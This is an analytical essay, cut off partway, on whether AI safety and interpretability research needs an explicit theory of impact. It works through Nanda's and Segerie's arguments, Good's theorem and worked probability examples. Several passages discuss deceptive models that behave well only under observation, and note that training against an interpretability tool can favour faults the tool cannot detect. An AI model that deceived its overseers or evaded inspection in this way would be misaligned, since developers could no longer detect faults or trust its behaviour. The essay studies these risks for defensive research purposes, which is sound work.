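# Does AI safety research need an explicit theory of impact?

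## The question, and what a theory of impact is

AI safety research is meant to reduce the chance that advanced AI systems cause serious harm. It includes work on training AI models to behave well, on testing and monitoring them, and on the laws and company rules under which people build and release them. A theory of impact is an account of the steps by which a piece of research would lead to a better outcome in the world. Charities and governments mostly call this a "theory of change". People in the field disagree about whether a safety project needs one, and much of the argument has been about interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained AI models.

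Developers train a chatbot rather than writing the rules by which it answers questions. They start with a neural network, a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers. They run it on a vast number of examples, and after each batch an algorithm shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the outputs. The finished model works, often very well, but how it works still needs explaining, because training doesn't produce a description of it.

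This is why AI models are called black boxes, systems whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose inner workings they do not understand. But researchers can read every one of a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers) and every activation (the intermediate results of the arithmetic on a given prompt), as Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, pointed out in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. "We just don't know what any of it means," Nanda said. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from those numbers what the model computes.

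Looking inside a model is attractive for safety because a model can give good answers on every test for reasons that would fail elsewhere, and tests of behaviour alone may not reveal this. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues for this reason that rigorous safety evaluations should include methods that look inside the model. Apollo tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, so it has a stake in the answer. Few people in the field would dispute the general point, though they disagree about how much of the field's effort it justifies.

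### Nanda's question and Segerie's reply

*A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) collects nineteen arguments for why interpretability might reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Nanda worked at the AI company Anthropic at the time and said the list was personal. Most entries name a use for interpretability. For example, developers could check a finished model for faults before releasing it, regulators could write better rules if they had tools for inspecting models, and researchers could spot trouble halfway through training, before a model became good enough to hide it.

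In an entry unlike the others, labeled "epistemic learned helplessness", Nanda wrote, "Idk man, do we even need a theory of impact?", and asked in what world it would not help to understand how black-box systems actually work.

Psychologists use "learned helplessness" for the passivity of an animal or person who has found that effort makes no difference. Scott Alexander applied the term to arguments in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013, reposted 2019). Alexander had read Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistorical books and found them obviously correct, then had the same reaction to the rebuttals, to the rebuttals of those rebuttals, and so on. Alexander reasoned that if false arguments in some field sound as good as true ones, an argument's persuasiveness is no evidence that it is true, and a sensible person ignores it and keeps the opinion they started with. On ancient history, Alexander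 accepted the views of archaeology professors.

Nanda does not spell out the connection, but a natural reading is that almost nobody can test the long, clever arguments about how today's research will one day avert a catastrophe. A researcher who has watched several of these arguments gain support and then fail might therefore reasonably stop weighing them and simply presume that it is better to understand a powerful machine than not to.

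The entry is half a joke, and it has an awkward consequence that the joke conceals: the same distrust would dispose of the other eighteen entries too. It would also dispose of most arguments *against* interpretability. And archaeology has professors to defer to, whereas AI safety has no comparable body of settled opinion on which research will matter. A small discussion group that Nanda ran did not think much of the entry. Its members rated all nineteen arguments and put this one fifteenth, while using interpretability to catch a deceptive model came second. (Nanda warned readers not to take these off-the-cuff ratings seriously.)

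In August 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught courses on AI safety, went through Nanda's list item by item in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. The post opens with an audience member at one of Segerie's talks on interpretability asking what the point of it was. Segerie's reply to the fourteenth entry is brief. Understanding doesn't help, Segerie wrote, in "the worlds where we have limited resources, where we are funding constrained", and the reply also cites "opportunity costs". The opportunity cost of a project is the value of the best alternative use of the same money, time or equipment. Segerie also noted "dual use", which means that knowledge gained for safety can help people build more dangerous systems.

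Most of this reply does not contradict Nanda. Nanda asked when understanding would be unhelpful, and Segerie described when something else would be *more* helpful, which could be true even if understanding always helped. Only the remark about dual use answers Nanda's question directly, since it allows that some knowledge could do net harm. Segerie's post also grants that some researchers should be doing interpretability, and asks for a more careful comparison with the alternatives. The two sides therefore agree more than the tone suggests, and finding where they disagree requires knowing what Nanda was proposing to do without.

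### The parts of a theory of impact

*Theory of change*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good efficiently, gives the example of a charity that hands out bednets. People in a malarial region then have nets, they use them, fewer of them catch malaria, and fewer die. Listing the steps makes it obvious that the plan could fail if people have nets but don't sleep under them. A charity that counted only the nets it distributed would not notice this problem.

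Research has the same structure with the middle less visible. A theory of impact for a research project has five parts:

- the output, such as a tool, a measurement, a proof or a finding;
- the people who use it, who are usually not the people who made it;
- what those people do that they would not have done otherwise;
- the harm that this change in their conduct averts;
- the assumptions that have to hold for each step to lead to the next.

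Stanford Impact Labs' *Unlocking Research Potential* reduces most of a theory of impact to one sentence for academics to fill in: if we do X, then this actor will do Y, with outcome Z. The template is crude, but it forces the writer to name who will act. "If we understand neural networks better, AI will be safer" does not fit it, because it doesn't say who would use that understanding or what they would do with it.

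A theory of impact depends mostly on its assumptions. The UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026), the official guidance on evaluating public policy, recommends that a thorough theory of change state the assumption behind every causal step and the evidence for it, along with any other mechanisms that could produce the same result. It also suggests writing out a "negative programme theory", which covers all the reasons why the steps might not happen. It calls for officials to keep revising the theory as evidence arrives, so writing one does not commit anyone to a fixed prediction. Here, a theory of impact is explicit when its author has stated it so that someone else can check each step. A researcher's hunch may be a good theory, and even a correct one, but a colleague who doubts it can't check the steps until they are stated.

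In conversation, a motive, a forecast or a research plan can pass for a theory of impact. A scientist who says they find the inside of a neural network fascinating, or that they badly want to prevent a catastrophe, has explained why they work but not what the work will do. A forecast, such as "within five years we will be able to trace most of a large model's reasoning", may come true without anybody using the result. A research plan sets out experiments in order and typically stops at publication, the point where a theory of impact gets difficult.

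A theory of impact is most likely to be confused with a list of possible benefits, which is what most of Nanda's list is. Nanda presented the entries as scattered, early thoughts. The entry on norms, for example, is roughly that if interpretability becomes easier, people may come to expect a company to inspect a model before deploying it. This describes a worthwhile outcome but not how to reach it. A theory of impact would also explain whether the company's customers or a regulator would expect the inspection, what the company would do if it found something alarming, and whether a cheaper test would have found the same thing.

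*Impact stories for model internals* (2023), a write-up of a workshop exercise based on Nanda's list, shows what spelling out a theory of impact involves. The organiser suggested asking of each proposed use how much human understanding it requires, how complete that understanding must be, and whether one could get the same result without looking inside the model. The question about completeness separates uses that sound alike. Finding one dangerous ability in a model is valuable even if the method is a hack, but showing that a model has *no* dangerous abilities requires researchers to be extremely thorough, and a method that explains a modest fraction of the model's behaviour is almost no help.

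### Working backward and working forward

Researchers can choose a project by backchaining or forward-chaining. Backchaining starts from the desired result and works out what it requires. For example, to avoid releasing a deceptive model, a company needs a reliable test for deception. To build that test, it needs to know what deception looks like inside a network, so someone should study that now. Forward-chaining starts from current findings and explores the questions they raise. A researcher might notice an odd regularity in how a model stores information, find that it can be measured cleanly, and study it further to see where it leads.

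Backchaining more or less produces a theory of impact. Forward-chaining researchers can add one, but it is usually looser and often comes after the fact. The *theory of change* page recommends mapping the path backward from the impact. Segerie's post ends by recommending the same for AI safety, working backward from specific disaster scenarios and then criticizing the resulting theories to see which survive.

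Richard Ngo, who had worked on AI safety and governance, objected strongly in the comments. Ngo wrote that safety researchers rely too much on backchaining and too little on finding lines of inquiry that give useful feedback from the world, while most machine-learning researchers have the opposite fault. Segerie replied that the post's own suggestions for technical work should also count as forward-chaining, and that one can judge a research direction only by going through its particular difficulties. The two largely agreed, then, that a researcher should do some of each. Nanda, looking back on the longlist in a later review, sided largely with Ngo and admitted going "back and forth" on whether thinking about impact from day to day is better than just doing good science. Either way, Nanda thought it better to have several theories in mind than to reason back from one specific and fragile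 theory.

How fragile a single theory can be is easiest to see with numbers.

### An example: auditing a model for deception

Suppose a team is building a tool that inspects a finished model for deception. People in the field call a model deceptive if it behaves well under observation because doing so serves some other goal, and would behave differently given a real opportunity. Such a model passes ordinary tests. Nanda's longlist gives a reason to hope that inspecting the model's internals would work better: training gives a model feedback on its outputs but not on its internal representations, so a deception that doesn't show in the outputs might still be visible in the activations.

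The team's theory has four steps. The probabilities below are invented, and each applies when the model is deceptive and the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | What it assumes | Probability | Product if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool detects the fault | Deception leaves a trace that the tool can read | 0.6 | 0.140 |
| The developer acts on the finding | Managers believe it and accept a delay | 0.7 | 0.120 |
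| The developer fixes the fault or withholds the model | Engineers understand the fault, or the company holds out against commercial pressure | 0.5 | 0.168 |
| No rival releases an equally dangerous model | Rivals are behind, or run similar checks | 0.4 | 0.210 |

The chance that the whole chain holds is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.084, or about one in twelve. The plan usually fails even though every step except the last is at least as likely as not to hold. This would surprise many people who had only the sentence "we could audit models for deception" to go on.

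The last column is more useful than the product. It shows what the product would be if one step became certain and the others stayed the same. A perfect detector, which might take a whole career to build, would raise it from 0.084 to 0.14. Certainty about the rivals would raise it to 0.21, but no interpretability researcher can provide that. On these numbers, most of the room for improvement lies outside the team's own contribution. The team might do more good by making its tool cheap enough for every company to adopt than by raising the detection rate.

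Segerie quotes a comment on Nanda's list in which Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had already made the point about rivals. Shah wrote that auditing a trained model "does not have a great story for wins". He argued that if the model is fine, it would have been fine without the audit, and if it is lethal, the company holds it back "and someone else destroys the world instead".

The first half of the dilemma matters because the figure of 0.084 applies only to deceptive models. If one model in ten is deceptive, the chance that auditing a given model averts a disaster falls to 0.0084. The second half is the fourth step in the chain, and if its probability is close to zero, so is the product, however good the tool is. Shah preferred to use interpretability during training, where fewer conditions have to hold: training would otherwise have produced deception, and the tool removes it.

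The dilemma does leave a gap, because a developer who finds a fault might repair it. Charlie Steiner, whom Segerie also quotes, doubted that retraining would do this. Steiner argued that the second attempt will go the same way as the first unless somebody understands what went wrong. So the third step needs a tool that helps engineers diagnose the cause of a fault as well as detect it. That is a different design goal from detection alone, and the team would want to know this before building anything.

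The first step also assumes that a deceptive model contains some trace of deception for the tool to find. In another passage that Segerie reproduces, Evan Hubinger observed that such a model need not be planning any deception when it is inspected, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for waking up in a jungle, so there may be no trace to find. Even if there is one, the team should subtract the detections that would have happened without the tool. Suppose cheaper behavioural tests would catch two thirds of the faults that the tool catches. The tool then adds only 0.2 to the probability of detection, not the 0.6 in the table, and the product drops to 0.028.

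Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) is a real example of a written-out theory of this sort. It describes how several kinds of audit might reduce risk and lists eight assumptions behind them. These concern, among other things, progress in interpretability, what regulations will require, the cost of audits, and whether a handful of companies will continue to control the most powerful systems. Apollo concedes that there is little point in auditing if developers do not have to act on what auditors find. It adds that if the assumptions are wrong, auditing may not be a good use of additional talent and time. Funders and Apollo's own staff can therefore watch for signs that the assumptions are failing.

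### Where the multiplication misleads

A product of four guesses looks more solid than it is, and the errors do not all run in one direction.

The largest error may come from dependence between the steps. Multiplying the numbers is correct only if each is the probability of that step *given* the earlier ones, and people filling in such a table tend to judge each step on its own. Suppose the world is equally likely to be cautious or careless about AI. The last three steps have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in the cautious world, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 in the careless one. Their averages are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, the same as the figures in the table, but the steps now tend to succeed or fail together. The whole chain has a 0.302 probability of success in the cautious world and 0.006 in the careless one. The average is 0.154, nearly twice the original answer. Dependence can also lower the probability,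 for instance if the faults a tool finds most readily are the ones engineers would have caught anyway.

A single chain also omits every other route to a benefit. An audit that fails to stop one release may still produce evidence that persuades a government to act. Apollo suggests that companies expecting an audit may take more care beforehand, and that good evaluations would let researchers test alignment techniques repeatedly and learn from failures that do no damage. In a note added to the comment in March 2023, Shah thought it had undersold auditing, since a company known to audit its models deeply may give its rivals less reason to race. If three such routes each have a 0.05 chance of working, independently of one another and of the main chain, the chance that at least one of the four works is about 0.21. Nanda prefers to keep many theories in mind for this reason, but the calculation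 holds only to the extent that the routes are independent, and a developer that ignores auditors would block several at once.

Dividing a step into smaller ones can also lower the product of the probabilities without any new information. Suppose "the developer acts" has a probability of 0.7. If someone splits it into the engineers believing the result, the managers hearing of it and the board agreeing to a delay, and gives each a modest-sounding 0.8, the probability falls to 0.51. A chain made only of benefits also leaves out harm. Apollo lists false confidence among the limits of auditing. In the invented example, the tool misses four deceptive models in ten, and a clean report on one of those could lead a company to relax its other precautions.

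The table is still useful. The product of its numbers deserves little trust, but these corrections don't affect the list of assumptions or the finding that one of them (the behaviour of rivals) is outside the team's control. A critic who thinks 0.4 is too generous can say so and give reasons, which would be hard to do with a claim like "understanding is bound to help".

### Four questions in the word "need"

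When Nanda asked whether we need a theory of impact, the word "need" was covering several questions that have separate answers.

Segerie mainly questions whether understanding a black-box system is worth more than what the same people and money would otherwise have produced. One could share this doubt and still believe, without qualification, that such understanding is valuable. Resolving it requires comparing interpretability with the alternatives, and a theory of impact for interpretability alone covers only one side of that comparison.

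Ngo thinks people mostly can't foresee the uses of real breakthroughs. If so, researchers who must give a detailed chain in advance will invent one. The auditing example is one of the easier cases, because the team knows what its tool is for. A researcher studying, in general, how networks represent information would have trouble filling in the first row.

Finally, the person who must be able to explain how the research will help could be the scientist doing it, the manager who hires the scientist, the funder choosing between proposals, or only someone looking at the field as a whole. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a discussion, suggests a compromise. Research should ideally have either a clear argument for its eventual usefulness or some empirical grounding, such as measurable progress on a task, and work with neither is a cause for concern. But the discussion also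 allows that spending some resources on very speculative bets can be worthwhile without a clear theory of change. On that view, a funder could reasonably back a project whose author can't say how it will be useful, provided the funder knows why a few such projects are worth funding alongside the others.

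## Whether understanding a system can ever fail to help

Most objections to interpretability research concern the resources it requires. Nanda doubted that a correct explanation of how a model works could ever be unhelpful if it took no resources to obtain, and many people in the field would agree. In a comment on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Ngo called interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning (the training of large neural networks) and thought that "this by itself is sufficient to recommend it".

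People can value understanding for its own sake or for what it allows them to do. Segerie wondered whether much interpretability research was driven by curiosity, and thought that a passage on beauty by Chris Olah, a founder of the mechanistic branch, read like a hymn. Curiosity is a respectable motive, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Information Hazards* (2011) that some moral theories treat knowledge as part of a good life even when it hurts, so a dying mother might be better off learning that her son has died in a war. But people who give money to prevent an AI catastrophe want understanding that helps prevent it, and Nanda's own word was "helpful". Read that way, the claim is about usefulness, and there is a proof that supports it.

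### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that looking at evidence before making a decision, when doing so uses no resources, never lowers the decision's expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. His proof assumes an idealised person who always picks the option with the highest expected value. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

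The reason is simple. Someone who has looked can still do whatever they would have done without looking, and can also do something else if the evidence points that way. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives a short version of the proof. Write P(e) for the probability of seeing result e, and V(a, e) for the expected value of option a given that result. Then:

- deciding now is worth the maximum, over all options a, of the sum Σ P(e) × V(a, e);
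- looking first is worth the sum Σ P(e) × [the maximum, over all options a, of V(a, e)].

A person who decides now must pick one option for every possible result, while a person who looks at the result first can pick the best option for it. An average of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of an average. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares this with American tax policy. A government that can set a different tax regime in each state will never leave its citizens with less total income than if it had to impose one regime on all fifty, because it could always choose that same regime for every state.

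If one option is best whatever the result, looking gains nothing. The guarantee that looking does no harm also holds only on average. A gambler can lose money because of a free tip about a horse, even though listening to it was the right decision.

### A test before release

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a model, and that releasing a safe model is worth +10, releasing a misaligned one (a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend) is worth −200, and withholding the model is worth 0. The company should release the model only if the probability of misalignment is below 10/210, or about 4.8%.

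Suppose a free test of a model's internals catches 80% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and the company initially thinks its model has a 5% chance of being misaligned. Releasing the model untested would have an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 200 = −0.5, so the company would withhold it and get 0. With the test, the company releases the model if it passes and withholds it if it fails. The probability that the model is safe and passes is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and the probability that it is misaligned and passes is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. The expected value is now 0.855 × 10 − 0.01 × 200 = 6.55.

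If the company instead starts with a 0.1% probability of misalignment, releasing the model untested is worth 9.79. A flag would raise that probability to only 0.8%, well below the 4.8% threshold for withholding the model, so the company would release it anyway. The test is therefore worth nothing, even though it is as accurate as before.

| Starting probability of misalignment | Best expected value without the test | Expected value with the test | Value of the test |
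|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.79 | 9.79 | 0 |
| 1% | 7.90 | 8.51 | 0.61 |
| 5% | 0 | 6.55 | 6.55 |
| 10% | 0 | 4.10 | 4.10 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test has value only if the starting probability that a model is dangerous is between about 0.6% and 18%. Above that range, even a model that passes is too risky to release, so the test would not help a critic who puts the danger at one in four. It also would not help an executive who is nearly certain that the company's models are safe and would release even one that failed. Only a much more accurate test could change either person's mind.

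### What the theorem assumes

Good's proof is valid, so a real exception has to break one of its conditions:

- The information costs nothing in money, time or missed opportunities.
- The person revises their beliefs by the rules of probability, then picks the option with the highest expected value, and knows in advance that they will do both.
- Looking does not change how well any of the options would turn out.
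- Exactly one of the possible results will occur, and the person will know which one it was.
- The person who learns the result also makes the decision, and the calculation uses that person's own values.

Segerie's remark about opportunity cost is a separate argument, against the condition that the information is free. The other conditions can fail even when that one holds.

Schwarz gives an example in which looking something up changes the outcome. A reader prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the novel's suspense. If the reader first looks up who the villain is, the novel is spoiled and the biography becomes the better choice. Using an interpretability tool during training can also change the outcome, and more harmfully. If a developer rewards a model whenever the tool finds nothing wrong, training favours models in which the tool finds nothing, including those whose faults it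 cannot detect. Segerie's post quotes an older warning that this kind of training "optimizes against interpretability".

Ahmed and Salow give a surprising example in which the condition about knowing which result occurred fails. A clock has a single hand and sixty unmarked positions, and you can read it only to within one position. Before looking, you may buy a bet for 60 cents that pays a dollar if the hand is on an odd number, or the same bet on even. Each is worth 50 cents to you, so you buy neither. If you look when the hand is on 53, you can tell only that it is on 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so you buy the bet on even and lose. You would buy the losing bet wherever the hand was, so looking is sure to cost you 60 cents.

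You could avoid being misled if you knew that your evidence was exactly "52 to 54", since you could then infer that the hand was at 53. Ahmed and Salow argue that your eyesight isn't good enough to tell you exactly what your evidence is, though they concede that philosophers dispute this description of the evidence. Blurred evidence does no harm on most questions. The example depends on a question, such as whether the number is odd or even, on which the evidence always favours the wrong answer.

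A more serious difficulty for interpretability is that Good's theorem applies only to an ideal reasoner. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) treat an explanation of an AI's prediction as something computed from the input and the prediction. They prove that a perfect reasoner who already has the input gains nothing from such an explanation, because it can only repackage information the reasoner has. The same goes for a whole model. Researchers can already read every number inside it, and a perfect reasoner could work out what those numbers imply without help. So the theorem doesn't apply to the people interpretability is meant to help.

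Whether explanations help people must therefore be tested by experiment, and the results are disappointing. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI assistance, in which adding explanations brought no significant improvement. They also reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting the words that had most influenced an AI's prediction raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. When people judged whether beer reviews were positive, one form of explanation lowered their accuracy by about two points.

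These experiments make it hard to assume that people who receive an explanation will decide better. They don't show that mechanistic interpretability is useless, because participants looked only briefly at explanations of single predictions, which is very different from engineers studying one model for months.

### Knowledge that no decision depends on

The zeros in the table are the clearest cases of understanding that fails to help. Ngo wrote that the way to get safety by design is to understand what goes on inside neural networks. Another commenter on Segerie's post called this an equivocation, because a few facts about a network's workings are crucial to its safety and many more are irrelevant. A complete account of a language model would include how it chooses French verb endings, but a decision about whether to release the model would probably not depend on this.

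A full explanation would also take a long time to read. One comment on the post estimated that, for a model with a trillion parameters, it would run to at least 200,000 pages. An ideal reasoner could skip the irrelevant pages effortlessly, but a safety team with a deadline could not. Bostrom calls this the information-burying hazard and gives the example of lawyers who hide an incriminating document by handing over so much archive material that the prosecution can't find it before the trial.

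Researchers have lately called for interpretability to be more practical. Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, for example, want to judge findings by the concrete decisions they make possible. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman, one of Guo's co-authors, replied to calls of this kind in 2026. Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, argues that a "concrete task" stays vague until researchers specify it as a decision problem. They have to set out:

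- the possible states of the world, such as whether or not a model's training data included toxic comments;
- the available actions, such as flagging the model or passing it;
- the signal, which is everything the person sees before choosing;
- the scoring rule, which gives each combination of action and state a value;
- the true probabilities that link the signals to the states.

A researcher who has done this can compute the best possible score with the signal and the best possible score without it. The gap is the most that any explanation could add. Hullman points out that this ceiling depends on the task and is the same for every explanation method, so a tool may do badly in a study because no explanation could have helped with that task. In the reanalysis of the beer reviews, the explanations carried almost no useful information beyond what people's own judgments contained. The researchers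 could have found this out beforehand by testing a few people without explanations.

Guo and colleagues tried the method on the toxic-data audit as well. The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that people can try to label. Three features held nearly all the information needed to tell the two kinds of model apart. Yet showing the auditor three features raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and showing five raised it by 4. The information was there, and the auditor mostly failed to use it. (The auditor was itself a language model standing in for a person, so this is weak evidence about human auditors.)

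Hullman's argument implies, in answer to Nanda's question, that understanding is unhelpful whenever nobody's action depends on it. One reply is that nobody yet knows which actions will depend on it. Rohin Shah, whom Segerie had quoted expressing doubts about auditing, took roughly this view of interpretability work at Google DeepMind. Shah expected the work to lead to new techniques but thought it very hard to predict which ones.

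Decision theory can handle future decisions. Suppose the company in the example is at 0.1% today, but sees a one-in-twenty chance that a later model will put it at 5%. A test that it can keep until then is worth 0.05 × 6.55, or about 0.33, even though it would change nothing now. The researcher also doesn't have to name one decision. Guo and colleagues suggest comparing explanations across a class of decision problems. An explanation that does better on all of them is better to have, whichever problem comes up.

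This reply works, but it proves less than Nanda needs. Almost any fact might be useful to someone someday, including the one about French verbs, so possible future use gives no reason to study one part of a model before another. Researchers who prefer to look for traces of deception rather than rules of grammar have already guessed which decisions will matter, and that guess is the beginning of a theory of impact.

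### When other people learn it too

Good's theorem is about one person who learns something and then acts, but research findings spread, and the people who act on them have their own goals.

Bostrom defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He observes that nobody argues for ignorance in general, but people protect it in many particular cases. For example, courts keep certain information from jurors, and drug trials do not tell patients whether they got the placebo. Several of the hazards he lists could apply to AI research. A general idea can be dangerous even without details, because showing that something is possible encourages others to try it. Drawing attention to a published fact can also be dangerous, because it saves an adversary from having to search for it. And if a country develops a new weapon, its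 enemies may have copied it by the time a war begins. Bostrom's paper describes how true information can do harm, but does not try to estimate how often it does or how the harms compare with the benefits.

Understanding a system can do harm even without an enemy or a leak. In the earlier release decision, suppose the starting probability of misalignment is 20% and outsiders would bear most of the damage from a misaligned model. The company counts releasing such a model as −50, although the true figure for the world is still −200. Without the test, the company expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2 from a release, so it withholds the model. With the test, it expects 0.72 × 10 − 0.04 × 50 = 5.2 from releasing the model only if it passes, so it adopts that policy. For the world, the policy is worth 0.72 × 10 − 0.04 × 200 = −0.8, which is worse than the 0 from withholding the model.

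The test in this example is free and accurate, and the company understands it perfectly. Everyone else is still worse off, because the test gave the company the confidence to take a risk that falls mainly on other people. If the starting probability is 5%, the test makes everyone else better off, because the company would have released the model untested and the test stops most of the bad releases. So whether the same research protects the public can depend on whether the developer would have released the model without it.

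### Findings that help build stronger models

The harm people worry about most in practice is dual use. Segerie thought companies would find it easier to use interpretability findings to build stronger models than to make models safer, because developers have clear measures of a model's capability but no comparable measure of its safety.

Segerie wrote that Anthropic's research on induction heads had already led to better designs. Induction heads are components of the transformer, the standard design for language models. They look for an earlier occurrence of the current word in a text and predict that the same thing will follow it again. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* examines the evidence for Segerie's claim. A transformer's attention mechanism, which relates each word to the others, needs computation that grows with the square of the text's length. In December 2022 the designers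 of a system called H3 proposed a way to handle long texts with less computation. To explain it, they sketched how a small transformer could solve a memory task, and they credited the induction-heads paper with inspiring the sketch. The designers of a successor called Hyena went further, listing research on the inner mechanisms of transformers, including Nanda's paper, among the things without which their work "would not have been possible".

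Segerie's other example is the logit lens, a technique for reading a model's provisional answer partway through its computation. A safety researcher might use it to watch a model's reasoning develop. Engineers have used nearly the same idea to make models run faster, by letting a model skip the remaining steps once its answer has settled. But Segerie admits that the paper describing this speedup doesn't cite the logit lens, so the engineers may well have come up with the idea independently.

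The link from interpretability to capabilities is documented in the induction-heads case but doubtful in the other. Even an acknowledgement does not prove that the new design would have come later, or not at all, without the research. *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, a discussion with contributions from several people in the field, concludes that interpretability has led to very few capability gains, and that most advances have come from broad insights plus trial and error. Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher and frequent critic of the field, added that making a model more interpretable usually makes it less capable. Ngo put the whole worry far down the list of concerns.

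Nanda thought that interpretability had done little for capabilities because researchers weren't yet good at it, which is also why it had done little for safety. If the two kinds of usefulness grow together, this reassuring record may not last. Segerie also quotes Peter Barnett, who became less sceptical of the danger, reasoning that trial and error gets more expensive as models grow, so developers may start looking to interpretability for ideas.

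The case study includes a blunter argument that the field does net harm. It says that making models safe is harder than making them stronger and fewer people work on it, so any general-purpose discovery will mostly be used to make models stronger. A reply on the same page is that if there are already many ways to make a model stronger, one more may add very little, whereas a single workable method could matter enormously for a problem that has none. The number of people who use a discovery therefore doesn't determine how much difference it makes to each problem.

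People draw different practical conclusions. Nate Soares, who thinks the danger is real, would like a large interpretability community that shares its findings internally and promises not to use them to build stronger models. Nanda opposed that much secrecy and thought that work too harmful to publish was probably not worth doing. The case study recommends aiming research at what models value, rather than at how they work in general, so that the results are more likely to serve safety. Shah replied to Segerie that the dual-use objection applies to any technique for building models that do what people want, not only to interpretability.

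The evidence in these discussions favors Shah and Nanda's side of the argument about interpretability as it stood in 2023. But the answer depends on the particular finding, because a general insight into how transformers work carries very different risks from a detector for one kind of deception.

### False assurance and safetywashing

A company can also be harmed by wrongly believing that it understands a model. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) warns that false but convincing explanations lead to unsupported confidence in AI.

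Overrating a test can leave a company worse off than having no test. At a starting probability of 10%, a company that believes its test catches 80% of misaligned models will release any model that passes, and expects a value of 4.1. If the test catches only half of them, the true value is 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 200 = −1.9. At a starting probability of 5%, the same overrated test still yields 3.55, which is better than withholding every model. An overrated test does the most damage when the danger is high enough that only a very good test could justify a release.

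Segerie thought such mistakes were easy to make. After studying induction heads for five hours, Segerie had a strong feeling of understanding and not much more. Segerie also cites a study which found that popular methods for highlighting the pixels behind an image classifier's decision are often misleading. Newer tools carry the same risk, and their output is harder to distrust because it is fluent text rather than a blurry picture. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, points out that a tool which translates a model's activations into plain English can invent the thoughts that somebody is using it to monitor.

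A defender of Nanda can object that none of this is understanding. Nanda asked about *actually* understanding how the systems work, and a false explanation doesn't qualify. Bostrom likewise leaves false information out of his catalogue. The objection is logically right, but people can only fund research, which produces some true explanations and some false ones, and for a while the two look the same. Shah's remedy is to use interpretability on practical tasks, such as fixing a fault in a model, because a researcher who has misunderstood the model will fail at the task.

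True results can also mislead. In the example with a starting probability of 10%, a model that passes a test correctly rated at 80% still has a 2.4% chance of being misaligned. Managers who are eager to launch may hear only that it passed. Bostrom calls this a biasing hazard, in which true information leads people further astray by strengthening a bias they already have.

Research can also mislead people who never read it. "Safetywashing", a term modelled on "greenwashing", means using safety work to make a company or its products look safer than they are. Segerie suspected that some safety research serves mainly to legitimise the development of stronger models at large AI companies. Even if every finding in that research were correct, it could do harm if politicians, employees or customers saw that a company had a distinguished interpretability team and concluded that it had the risks under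 control.

Segerie supports this with a personal impression and a quotation from somebody who shared it, which is weak evidence that it happens. Measuring it would be hard, because we would need to know how strictly a government would have treated the same company without its safety team. Segerie made a related complaint that interpretability encourages people to think they must build dangerous AI and then make it safe. Ngo replied impatiently that arguments for not doing useful work because it might encourage others to behave badly are sometimes correct in theory, but that in practice "perfect is often the enemy of the good". That seems a fair answer to a vague suspicion, but it would be a poor one if a company were citing its interpretability research as a reason to avoid regulation.

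### What is left of the claim

Nanda's presumption holds in a narrower form. True knowledge about a model that takes no resources to obtain is worth having for someone who has a decision to make, can judge how far to trust what they have learned, and will bear the consequences of getting it wrong. Outside those conditions it can be useless and sometimes harmful, although the documented harms from interpretability are small so far. A researcher who wants to rely on the presumption therefore has to know roughly who will learn the result and what they are likely to do with it. Those are two parts of a theory of impact, which the presumption was supposed to make unnecessary.

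## Opportunity cost and the case for comparing research directions

Good's theorem applies only to information that takes no resources to get, but research always takes the time of people who could have done something else. At a starting probability of misalignment of 1%, the test in the earlier example was worth 0.61 to the company. If the engineers who built it could have produced something worth 1 in the same months, building it left the company 0.39 worse off, even though the test is accurate and the company uses it properly. Segerie's reply to Nanda was about such losses, which people overlook if they ask only whether a project is useful.

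### What opportunity cost is

Suppose a researcher can spend the next year on one of three projects, which would do 10, 8 and 7 units of good. The opportunity cost of the 10-unit project is 8, the value of the best alternative. It isn't 15, because the researcher could not have done both of the others. The 8-unit project has an opportunity cost of 10, so choosing it is a mistake even though it would do substantial good.

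Opportunity cost is different from expense. A volunteer who spends a year on a project draws no salary, but the opportunity cost of that year is just as high as if they were paid. Using a computer cluster that would otherwise stand idle has almost no opportunity cost, even if the cluster was very expensive.

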